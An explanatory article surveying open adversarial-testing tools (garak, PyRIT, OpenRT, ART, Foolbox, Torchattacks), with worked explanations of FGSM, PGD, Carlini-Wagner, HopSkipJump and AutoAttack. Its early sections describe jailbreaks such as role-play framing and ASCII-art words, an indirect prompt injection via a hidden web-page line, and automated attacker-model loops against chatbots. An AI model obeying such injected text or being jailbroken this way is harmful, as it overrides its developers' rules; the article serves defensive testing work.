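# Open tools for adversarial testing of image classifiers, language models and reinforcement-learning agents

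## What does an adversarial testing tool do?

An adversarial testing tool is a program that attacks an AI system, called the target, so that the people who run the system can learn how it fails before a malicious attacker does. Targets come in three broad kinds: image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture; language models and the applications that use them; and reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward how to act in a game or simulator or control a machine. Many of the tools are open source, so anyone can read an attack's code and run it.

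Adversarial testing is part of red teaming, a term that computer security took from warfare. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system. A library does this on a small scale when it has two people spend an afternoon trying to make its new catalogue chatbot recommend books that don't exist. A tool automates these attempts and can send thousands in one run.

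NIST dates the first attacks on machine-learning spam filters to 2004 and the first effective attacks on neural networks to 2013. Tools for testing language models came much later. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) reported in *garak*, a paper describing the testing tool of that name, that testers of image systems had libraries such as ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox), while testers of language models still depended on whatever code researchers had released with their papers.

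### The vocabulary

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. For example, adding a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a cat "toaster". The change can also be visible. NIST's survey includes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead road-sign classifiers.

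A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its rules forbid. For example, a puzzle site might forbid its chatbot to reveal the solution to today's riddle. A visitor could jailbreak the chatbot by asking it to write a short play in which the characters solve the riddle and say the solution.

In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions placed in data that the application reads, and the user does nothing wrong. For example, an assistant summarising a pancake recipe on a web page might write in pirate speech because the page contains a hidden line about pirates. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and likens it to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Some sources use the term more broadly. NIST calls the pancake case *indirect* prompt injection and also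 recognises a direct kind, in which the user types the overriding instructions, and Derczynski and colleagues class several well-known jailbreaks as prompt injection.

Fuzzing comes from software testing. For example, a tester might take a valid date in a booking form, change characters at random, and submit thousands of variants to find one that crashes the form. A prompt fuzzer changes prompts instead, and uses the variants that come closest to a failure as starting points for the next round.

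In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. For example, a heating controller that switches the boiler on below 19 degrees follows a very simple policy. In writing on language models, "policy" more often means a company's rules of use. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, which is one run from start to finish.

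### One test, from start to report

Nearly all the tools have the same four parts: a target, a source of attacks, a judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, and a report. Many add a search loop, which uses the result of one attack to choose the next.

Suppose the answer to the riddle is "a candle", and the tester wants to know whether the chatbot can keep it secret. The tester first connects the tool to the chatbot and chooses the chatbot's settings, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the temperature (how random its replies are). The source of attacks then supplies an opening prompt. This may come from a file, or an attacker model (a second language model) may write it from a description of the goal. The tool passes the chatbot's reply to the judge, which here could be one line of code that searches for the word "candle".

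If the chatbot refuses, the search loop starts. The attacker model receives the refusal and the judge's verdict and writes a new prompt. This repeats until the judge counts a success or the test reaches a limit of, say, 20 prompts. The tool then reports each prompt and reply with its verdict.

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found this architecture in all four of the language-model tools they compared in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. The tools differ most in the loop. When garak was released, many of its attacks sent a fixed sequence of prompts without revision. Its developers conceded that this makes an audit brittle and covers little of the space of possible inputs, so they added an attacker model. In the multi-turn attacks of PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming framework, the judge's verdict after each reply also determines whether the conversation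 continues.

The same outline fits the other two kinds of target fairly well. For an image classifier, the source of attacks is an algorithm that computes changes to pixels, and the judge only compares two labels. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the attack might be a disturbance to the agent's sensors, and the judge measures how far the return drops.

The documentation is hard to read because every project uses its own terms. The table compares the terms in garak, Microsoft's documentation of PyRIT, and the OpenRT framework (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) with the general terms in Brokman's comparison.

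| Part | garak | PyRIT | OpenRT | Brokman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | generator | target | model | target LLM |
| Source of attacks | probe | dataset, attack | dataset, attack | attacker |
| Rewriting of a prompt before it goes out | buff | converter | part of the attack | no separate name |
| Running of the whole test | harness | attack | orchestrator | no separate name |
| Judge | detector | scorer | judge | evaluator |
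| Record of results | report, hitlog | memory | evaluator | report |

Two of these names are easy to misunderstand. In garak, the "generator" is the system under attack, because it generates the replies. In Brokman's terms, an "evaluator" decides whether an attack succeeded, but in OpenRT it adds up the judge's decisions.

### Access and budgets

How an attack can search depends on its access to the target. A white-box attack has access to the model's weights and gradients. Gradients measure how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A black-box attack has access only to outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the ordinary interface, and says the main reason to use white-box attacks is to test against a worst-case adversary.

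Definitions of white-box and black-box attacks vary. NIST's white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model, and an attacker who has the weights without the data counts as "gray-box", though many tools would call that white-box. NIST's black-box category includes attacks that read the model's confidence scores as well as attacks that get only the final label, while Wang and colleagues restrict it to the final output. Scores give an attacker far more information than labels alone, so it's worth checking which kind of black-box attack a tool covers. An attacker without full access to the target can still use white-box methods by crafting an adversarial example on a substitute model to which they do have full access, then sending it to the target. Such examples often transfer.

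A black-box search usually has a query budget, the maximum number of times it may call the target, because calls cost money and providers limit how often they can be made. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The other common limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the largest change to an input that an attack may make. Without one the problem is trivial, since replacing the cat with a picture of a toaster would also change the label. A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, here between 0 and 1, and the perturbation δ is the list of differences between the altered image and the original. A norm turns that list into a single size. Two are standard:

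$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and it grows as more values change.

Limits on L-infinity and L2 size permit quite different attacks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every number by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, gives a change with an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of about 12. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L-infinity size of 1, the maximum, but an L2 size of only about 1.7. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows only the first change, and an L2 budget of 2 allows only the second. A claim such as "robust at ε = 2" can't be interpreted without the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

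### Counting successes

Most tools summarize a run as an attack success rate (ASR), which depends heavily on whether it is calculated per attempt or per goal. Suppose a test sends 20 prompts for each of 10 goals, and the judge counts 8 successes spread over 6 of the goals. The ASR is 4% per attempt (8 of 200) and 60% per goal (6 of 10), counting a goal as a success if at least one prompt succeeds.

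*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that "attack success rate" suggests the share of attempts that succeed, while published rates generally reflect the share of goals achieved. The paper also shows how repetition raises the chance of success. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and 392 tries, that probability is 98%.

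The number of replies sampled per prompt has a large effect on the measured success rate. In one test, Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, gave 50 replies to each of 160 prompts at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. The judge counted at least one success for 83% of the prompts. The study that supplied the prompts had reported 31% for a single reply, though with a different judge.

Even a written formula can leave the unit unclear. Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) in OpenRT as a share of "attack attempts", but their orchestrator stores one result for each harmful query, however many prompts the attack tried, so the ASR is a rate per query.

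### Why images, text and agents need different tools

Because pixel values are continuous, an attack on an image classifier can change them slightly and use the gradient to choose the direction, so the search is close to ordinary numerical optimisation. The result is also easy to check, because the correct label is already known and the norm measures the size of the change.

Text can't be changed gradually the way an image can. There is nothing halfway between "cat" and "cab", so an attack has to swap whole pieces of text and can use gradients only as a hint about which swap to try. The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two prompts can look completely different but mean the same thing. For example, NIST cites an attack that draws a forbidden word in ASCII art, which a chatbot can interpret although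 it would have refused the plain word.

Then somebody has to decide whether the reply is a failure. A search for the word "candle" would miss a reply in which the riddle bot describes a wax stick with a wick, but would count "I can't tell you whether it's a candle" as a failure. An image classifier that labels a cat a toaster is wrong in any setting, but Derczynski and colleagues say that a language model's failure in one setting may be no issue in another. They call detecting failures a severely challenging open problem.

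A tool that tests reinforcement-learning agents needs a running environment and has to score whole episodes, because each action changes what the agent sees next. For example, a disturbance might make a toy car steered by an agent drift two centimetres further to the left at each step. No single action looks bad, but after 50 steps the car is a metre off course. An agent can also make one plainly wrong move and then recover. Testing the policy on each observation separately misjudges both cases. Testing language-model agents that browse the web or run code poses some of the same problems, since the result of each action goes into the next prompt.

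These divisions are already becoming less clear for models that accept both images and text. OpenRT attacks such models, and its formal definition limits both the L-infinity size of the change to the image and how unnatural the text may look.

### What a result proves

If the riddle bot gives away the candle once, that is enough to show that it can, provided the judge was right, which a person can check by reading the transcript. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". The result applies only to the version and settings tested. Providers update live models, sometimes from day to day, so the same prompt may stop working.

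A run without successes shows only that this search, with this access and this budget, found nothing. If one prompt in a thousand of a certain type gets through, a test of 100 such prompts will find no successes about 90% of the time. If the public sends a million of them, roughly a thousand will succeed. A larger sample makes such failures easier to find, but only for attacks of the same type. In Wang and colleagues' tests of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, a multi-turn attack called RedQueen succeeded on 1.5% of the goals, while X-Teaming, in which several language models cooperate on the attack, succeeded on 90.5%.

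NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck can find. Proving that no failure exists requires a different kind of method, such as formal verification, which can sometimes prove that no change within a stated perturbation budget will alter a classifier's label. NIST leaves open whether formal verification can handle today's large models at an acceptable cost.

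## What do the vision attack libraries offer, and how does an attack run?

A vision attack library is a collection of attack algorithms that a tester can call from a short program. The tester supplies an image classifier and some labelled images, and the library returns altered copies that the classifier may misclassify. The best-known open-source libraries are CleverHans, Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Torchattacks. They share the same few standard attacks and differ mostly in which models they accept, what they cover beyond altered images, and whether anyone still maintains them.

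### Setting up an attack

*Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) presents a library of attacks for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. The example on the *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* page of PyPI, the index from which Python users install packages, takes two lines of code. The first specifies the model, an attack called PGD, a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and four steps. The second passes in a batch of images with their correct labels and returns altered images. The tester then runs the classifier on the altered images and calculates its robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly.

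Users can easily apply an attack at the wrong pixel scale. Many classifiers expect normalised images, made by subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing by a typical spread. If the spread is 0.225 and the attack applies its budget of 8/255 to the normalised values, the real change to the picture is at most 1.8/255, and the classifier will look much more robust than it is. Kim's guide to an older version of Torchattacks, *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch*, tells users to pass in images scaled from 0 to 1 and to put the normalisation inside the model.

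In ART, the tester wraps the model in a classifier object and specifies the pixel range and any normalisation there. The attack code deals only with this wrapper, which offers the same functions whichever framework the model uses (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, 2018). For a white-box attack, the wrapper must return gradients as well as predictions.

### FGSM

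The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, changes every pixel value once, by the full budget. It uses the loss $\mathcal{L}(x, y)$, a number that is high when the classifier gives label $y$ a low probability for image $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The altered image is

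$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)),\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel value's gradient, so a value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The clip function moves any value below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest limit.

This version is untargeted, so any wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to produce a particular label, such as "toaster". It uses "toaster" as $y$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that label.

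Nicolae and colleagues advise users not to supply the true labels for an untargeted attack, in which case ART uses the classifier's own prediction as $y$. Because the attack pushes the image away from that prediction, an image the classifier already gets wrong may be classified correctly after the attack. The tester should count any image misclassified before the attack as an error.

### A worked example with four pixels

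A simple classifier might compute a weighted sum of four grey pixels, with weights (1, −2, 0.5, 1.5). A positive sum means "cat" and a negative sum means "toaster". For the image (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), the sum is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.4, so the classifier outputs "cat" with a margin of 0.4.

An L-infinity attack may move every pixel by up to ε. FGSM lowers the three pixels with positive weights and raises the second pixel, whose weight is negative. Each pixel reduces the margin by ε times the size of its weight, which leaves

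$$0.4 - (1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1.5)\,\varepsilon = 0.4 - 5\varepsilon$$

The attack therefore succeeds once ε is above 0.08. With ε at 0.1, the image becomes (0.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5), the sum is −0.1 and the label is "toaster". With the common budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the sum only falls to 0.24 and the attack fails. No other change within that budget could lower the sum further, so the failure proves that the label is safe, but this holds only because the classifier is linear.

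The smallest L2 change looks different. It moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, and its size is the margin divided by the L2 norm of the weights:

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.5^2}} = \frac{0.4}{2.74} \approx 0.146$$

The second pixel moves by 0.107, more than any pixel has to move in the L-infinity attack, and the third moves by only 0.027.

The same arithmetic suggests why faint changes can fool classifiers of real images. If a linear classifier takes a colour image of 150,528 values and every weight has size 0.01, an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255 shifts the weighted sum by about 47. Random noise that moves each value up or down by the same amount typically shifts the sum by only about 0.12, because the changes mostly cancel out. Neural networks behave roughly like linear classifiers over a small enough region of inputs.

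### PGD

FGSM assumes that the gradient at the original image still points the right way at the edge of the budget. In a neural network it often doesn't, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed as an attack in 2017, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Writing δ for the change so far and α for the step size, each L-infinity step is

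$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_t,\ y)),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

The attack goes through the following steps:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move each pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: if any value is now more than ε from its original, bring it back to exactly ε. Keep all values between 0 and 1.
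4. Repeat for the chosen number of steps.

With an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change in proportion until its L2 size is within ε.

On the four-pixel image, with ε at 0.1 and α at 0.03, the cumulative change after each step is 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and then 0.10, because the projection limits it to ε. The margin falls from 0.4 to 0.25, 0.10, −0.05 and −0.10. FGSM reaches the same point in one step because a linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere.

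The number of steps matters more with a random start. In the PyPI example, four steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 8/255. If the value starts at the edge of the budget opposite to the direction the attack moves it, the four steps only return it to its value in the original photograph. Kim's guide uses 40 steps in its example of a strong attack.

A closely related attack in most of the libraries is the basic iterative method. ART implements it as L-infinity PGD without the random start.

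Kim compared FGSM with PGD, which takes more steps, on 50 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An ordinary classifier still labelled 34% of them correctly after FGSM, and none after PGD. Two classifiers trained to resist attacks labelled 48% and 62% correctly after FGSM, and 44% and 58% after PGD, a drop of only two images each.

### Carlini-Wagner

FGSM and PGD search for an error within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 searches for the smallest change that flips the label, usually measured in L2. It minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant $c$ times a penalty that applies while the original label still has the highest score. The constant sets how much weight flipping the label gets relative to keeping the change small.

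The result depends on the constant $c$. In the four-pixel example, with $c$ at 0.05, the search settles on a small change that leaves a margin of about 0.21, so the label never flips. Once $c$ is above roughly 0.107, the search stops at the boundary between "cat" and "toaster" with a change of size 0.146, which is the correct answer. For a neural network, nobody knows the right value in advance, so ART tries a series of values, lowering $c$ after a success and raising it after a failure. An optional confidence setting makes the attack continue until the wrong label leads by a specified amount. ART also represents each pixel with a variable that always converts back to a valid pixel value, so the search needs no clipping.

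The Carlini-Wagner attack involves more implementation choices than PGD, and the libraries make them differently. ART uses a simpler optimiser than Carlini and Wagner did, and its L-infinity version follows a different procedure from theirs. In Kim's comparison, Torchattacks, Foolbox and ART gave identical accuracies for FGSM and for PGD. Under Carlini-Wagner, however, one of the attack-resistant classifiers kept an accuracy of 14% with Torchattacks, 24% with ART and 32% with Foolbox. An attack with no limit on how much it changes an image can in principle flip every one, so the images still classified correctly must be failed searches and are not evidence of robustness. The sample was small and the library versions date from around 2021, but a Carlini-Wagner result should be reported with the library and settings used.

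### Attacks that see only labels

A decision-based attack is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's final label. HopSkipJump, one of several in ART, starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

In the four-pixel classifier example, suppose the attacker turns the second pixel fully white. The sum becomes −0.4 and the label changes to "toaster", but the change to the image is 0.4 in size. The attacker then tests the image halfway between this one and the original, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary, which is 0.2 from the original, to within 0.0004.

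That is still more than the 0.146 that a white-box attack would find. To improve on it, HopSkipJump sends many slightly different copies of the boundary image and records which ones the classifier labels "toaster". It averages the results to estimate the direction in which "toaster" becomes more likely. The attack then takes a step in that direction, searches the line back to the original image for a nearer boundary point, and repeats. Most of the queries in each round are used to estimate the direction.

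Other black-box attacks use the model's scores. ART has a wrapper that estimates gradients from a set number of predictions, so a tester can run a gradient attack without access to the model's weights. Torchattacks lists score-based attacks such as Square, but not HopSkipJump or its predecessor, the Boundary Attack.

### The four libraries compared

CleverHans is the oldest of the four; its repository dates from 2016. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) argued for shared reference implementations, because a researcher who tests a defence with a weaker version of an attack will overrate the defence. They promised that high accuracy on a CleverHans benchmark would correspond to a robust model. That was optimistic, since a correctly written attack can still be too weak for a particular model. CleverHans was first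 built on Google's TensorFlow framework. Its developers announced on GitHub that version 4.0.0 supports PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX (another Google framework) and drops TensorFlow 1.

Foolbox came from the Bethge Lab in Tübingen in 2017. Versions before 3 did their calculations in NumPy, a general numerical library, and the documentation of the time lists seven supported frameworks. For version 3, the developers rewrote Foolbox so that the same attack code runs directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. The example on PyPI's *Foolbox* page tests eight perturbation budgets at once, from 0 to 1, and returns the successes at each. Testing several budgets rather than one is good practice because the resulting curve shows where a classifier breaks down.

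IBM released ART in 2018 and moved it to the Linux Foundation's AI branch, LF AI, in 2020. It supports by far the widest range of models. Besides neural networks, it accepts decision trees and other classical models from libraries such as scikit-learn and XGBoost. For black-box attacks, it also accepts any Python function that returns predictions.

| | CleverHans | Foolbox | ART | Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
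| Frameworks | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others | PyTorch |
| Attacks, June 2024 count | 8 | 31 | 60 | not counted |
| Defences, June 2024 count | 1 | none | 37 | not counted |
| Kinds of threat | evasion | evasion | evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | evasion |
| Latest release | 4.0.0 (2021) | 3.3.4 (March 2024) | 1.20.1 (July 2025) | 3.5.1 (October 2023) |

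Microsoft's Counterfit, released in 2021, is a command-line tool that runs attacks from libraries such as ART, so the attacks it offers depend largely on those libraries. The tester describes the target once and then runs attacks on it.

### Four kinds of threat

FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump are all evasion attacks. Evasion is one of the four threats in IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* overview:

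- **Evasion** changes the input to a finished model.
- **Poisoning** changes the training data. For example, someone could upload hundreds of pigeon photographs labelled "parrot" to a bird app that learns from its users.
- **Extraction** steals a model through queries. A rival could send thousands of photographs to a paid plant-identification service and train a copy on the answers.
- **Inference** attacks the privacy of the training data. The simplest form tries to find out whether one particular photograph was in the training set.

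The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation divides the last group further. An attacker uses attribute inference to guess a missing personal detail, and model inversion or reconstruction to try to recover what the training data looked like.

According to IBM's slides for LF AI (2020), the threats reinforce one another. An attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can use it as the substitute model in a white-box attack on the original. A stolen copy may also leak more about its training data.

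The other three libraries concentrate on adversarial examples, so a model that withstands attacks from Foolbox or Torchattacks may still be vulnerable to data poisoning, model theft or privacy attacks. ART also has defences against several of these threats. For example, it can detect poisoned data and run adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data.

### Patches and object detectors

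An attacker outside the computer can't adjust every pixel that a camera records. A patch attack instead changes one small area by any amount, and the result can be printed as a sticker. The norms that limit ordinary evasion attacks don't suit patch attacks very well, so the natural limit is the size of the patch.

A printed patch also has to work from different angles and in different light. ART handles this with expectation over transformation, which averages the classifier's predictions and gradients over many random variations of the image. The current documentation lists cropping, rotation, brightness, contrast, noise and zoom blur among these variations. A patch that succeeds under all of them is more likely to work in the real world, but the tester still has to print and photograph it to find out.

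ART is also the only one of the four libraries with documented support for object detectors, which find objects in a picture and draw a box around each. An attack can make a detector miss a mug, label it as a bowl, or report a mug where there is none, so the judge has more to check than one label. ART includes two patch attacks made for detectors, DPatch and RobustDPatch. According to NewReleases' copy of the release notes for ART 1.19.1, that version corrected the PyTorch patch attack to account for detection data. The notes for version 1.20.0 list added support for YOLO detectors from version 8 on. Torchattacks expects a model to return one list of class scores per image, which a detector doesn't do.

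### How far the counts can be trusted

The attack and defence counts in the table come from Catal and Günther's *AdvSecureNet* (2024), which describes their own PyTorch library of the same name. They compared seven libraries on 26 June 2024 and left out Torchattacks. AdvSecureNet itself had eight attacks and two defences.

The counts for CleverHans and Foolbox should still hold, because neither has had a release since. ART's counts are harder to check. LF AI advertised 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules in April 2024, while Catal and Günther reported 60 and 37 two months later. As of June 2026, ART's documentation lists 56 evasion attacks, or 47 if versions of the same attack for different frameworks are counted once. Catal and Günther's figure of 60 probably also includes poisoning, extraction and inference attacks.

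The documentation also doesn't match the library exactly. It still lists TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, which version 1.20.0 removed along with any attacks that existed only for them, and it omits two evasion attacks that appear in the notes for version 1.19.0. The "ASR" in several entries' names stands for automatic speech recognition, not attack success rate.

A library with many attacks doesn't necessarily offer much variety. Torchattacks' documentation lists 37 entries, including two baselines that leave the image unchanged or add random noise. Another 21 have FGSM or PGD in their names. Many of these variants are useful, for example because their adversarial examples transfer better to other models, but they search in similar ways and can fail for similar reasons. For a first test, a few attacks that work differently are more useful than a dozen PGD variants. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of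 four attacks included in both ART and Torchattacks, takes this approach.

Catal and Günther also timed a 20-step PGD attack on the CIFAR-10 training images. On one graphics card, it took 11 minutes with ART and between 3 and 4 minutes with each of the other five libraries, including AdvSecureNet. Kim found a similar gap some years earlier. Developers of competing libraries ran both tests, but the results agree, and ART's support for so many frameworks may partly explain why it is slower. AdvSecureNet's main advantage is that it can spread an attack over several cards. Using seven cards cut its time from 3.5 minutes to 1.8.

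### Maintenance in 2026

ART is the most recently updated of the four, though its latest release as of June 2026 was from July 2025, according to pepy.tech. Foolbox had no commits in the year to June 2026, according to the repository tracker ecosyste.ms, and its developers say they test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, a version from 2021. Piwheels listed no Torchattacks release after October 2023. It's easy to install "torchattack", without the final "s", by mistake, but that is a separate PyTorch library, which had a release in December 2025. CleverHans's developers still describe it as under continual development, but Snyk, a software security company, rated it inactive in January 2025.

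An old library can still be useful, because the formula for PGD hasn't changed since 2017 and an old implementation remains correct as long as it runs. But it may not work with new versions of PyTorch or Python, and it will lack newer attacks if nobody adds them. A tester starting now might also look at SecML-Torch, a newer PyTorch library for the same kind of test, which had reached version 1.3 by February 2026.

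The testing software can have security flaws too. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* page describes one in ART up to version 1.20.1, in a component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs on a cluster. The component loads model files without a safety setting, so a malicious file can run its own code on the machine testing it. Anyone who uses it to test models from untrusted sources should do so on an isolated machine.

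## How can one tell a robust image classifier from a weak attack?

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed it. Both cases raise the measured robust accuracy, so a better attack can lower that figure, which is only an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy.

A formal proof can supply a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, lists a five-layer network with both a proof and an attack result. For changes within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the proof guarantees correct labels for 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and the attack leaves 32.64% correctly labelled. The network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack therefore lies between those figures, but it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Most classifiers in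 the ranking have no such proof, so a tester has to judge how good the attack was.

### How a default attack falls short

PGD, the usual default attack, requires the tester to choose the number of steps, the step size and the loss. If the steps are too few or too small, the search never reaches the edge of the budget, and very large steps can jump back and forth past the best point. But adding more steps often doesn't help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes. The loss mostly stopped improving after a few steps, so a high step count is little evidence that an attack is strong.

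The choice of loss can matter more. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "toaster". Cross-entropy, the standard loss, converts these scores into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no labels, but the probability of "dog" becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and "cat" gets exactly 100%. The gradient of the loss is then zero for every pixel, so PGD has no direction to follow.

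Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier that looked robust because the attack was weak. It labelled 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 79.67% after an attack that used cross-entropy, but a combination of attacks lowered its accuracy to 40.22%. Across 43 classifiers, changing the loss lowered the average robust accuracy under PGD by about 4 percentage points, while their automatic choice of step size lowered it by 1 or 2 points.

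Gradients can be zero without anyone intending it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in classifiers trained on voting data and traces it to rounding errors in PyTorch's arithmetic on Nvidia graphics cards. A modified loss function solved the problem.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier's gradients don't help an attack find adversarial examples, even though those examples still exist. The zero gradients above are an accidental case, but a defence can also mask gradients by design.

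The four-pixel classifier with weights (1, −2, 0.5, 1.5) labels the image (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) "cat". Suppose its developer tries to protect it by rounding each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before computing the sum. A tiny change to a pixel now leaves the sum unchanged, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image at any budget. The classifier looks perfectly robust, but the rounding has weakened it. An attack that had to move every pixel by more than 0.08 to get the label "toaster" now only has to move them by 0.051, because rounding moves them the rest of the way to (0.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5), where the sum is −0.1.

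Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which defences hide gradients, and a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA): the attack keeps the rounding when it computes the label but replaces it with a smooth approximation, or simply leaves it out, when it computes the gradient. On the four-pixel classifier, this recovers the original weights and FGSM succeeds.
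- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that change the image or the network at random, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. The remedy is to average over many draws, as ART does for printed patches.
- **Exploding and vanishing gradients** come from defences that process an image many times over, for example in a loop that tries to clean it. The gradient becomes huge or disappears on its way back through the loop. The remedy is to search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

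They then tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all with claims of high robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, reducing its accuracy to 55%. The other two, which both used adversarial training, kept accuracies of 47% and 15%, at different budgets.

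### AutoAttack

Breaking each of those defences took a tailored attack, which is slow and depends on the tester's skill. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a test that anyone could run without adjusting it. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

| Attack | Access | What it searches for | Fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | white-box | any wrong label within the budget | 100 steps |
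| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | white-box | each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels | 100 steps per label |
| Targeted FAB | white-box | the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels | 100 steps per label |
| Square Attack | black-box, with scores | any wrong label, by random changes | 5,000 queries |

APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, to explore widely. It checks its progress after 22 of the 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has stopped improving.

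The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss deals with the scaling problem. Writing $z_y$ for the score of the correct label and $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$ for the three highest scores in order, the untargeted version is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss is still −0.5 and the gradient does not vanish. The loss becomes positive when the classifier predicts the wrong label.

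AutoAttack needs no tuning because the step size adjusts automatically, the DLR loss is unaffected by the scale of the scores, and Croce and Hein kept every other setting the same for all datasets and norms. It combines four different attacks in case any one of them fails. For example, one CIFAR-10 classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under targeted APGD. On another classifier, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. All four attacks together cut it to 18.50%, because some succeeded on images where others failed.

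Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. They tested six randomised classifiers with a modified version that averages gradients over 20 random draws and omits FAB. It also gave lower figures than the original papers for all six, and did so at two budgets for three of them. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

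### RobustBench

AutoAttack is still the standard tool behind RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). RobustBench fixes the perturbation budget for each ranking. The budget is 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

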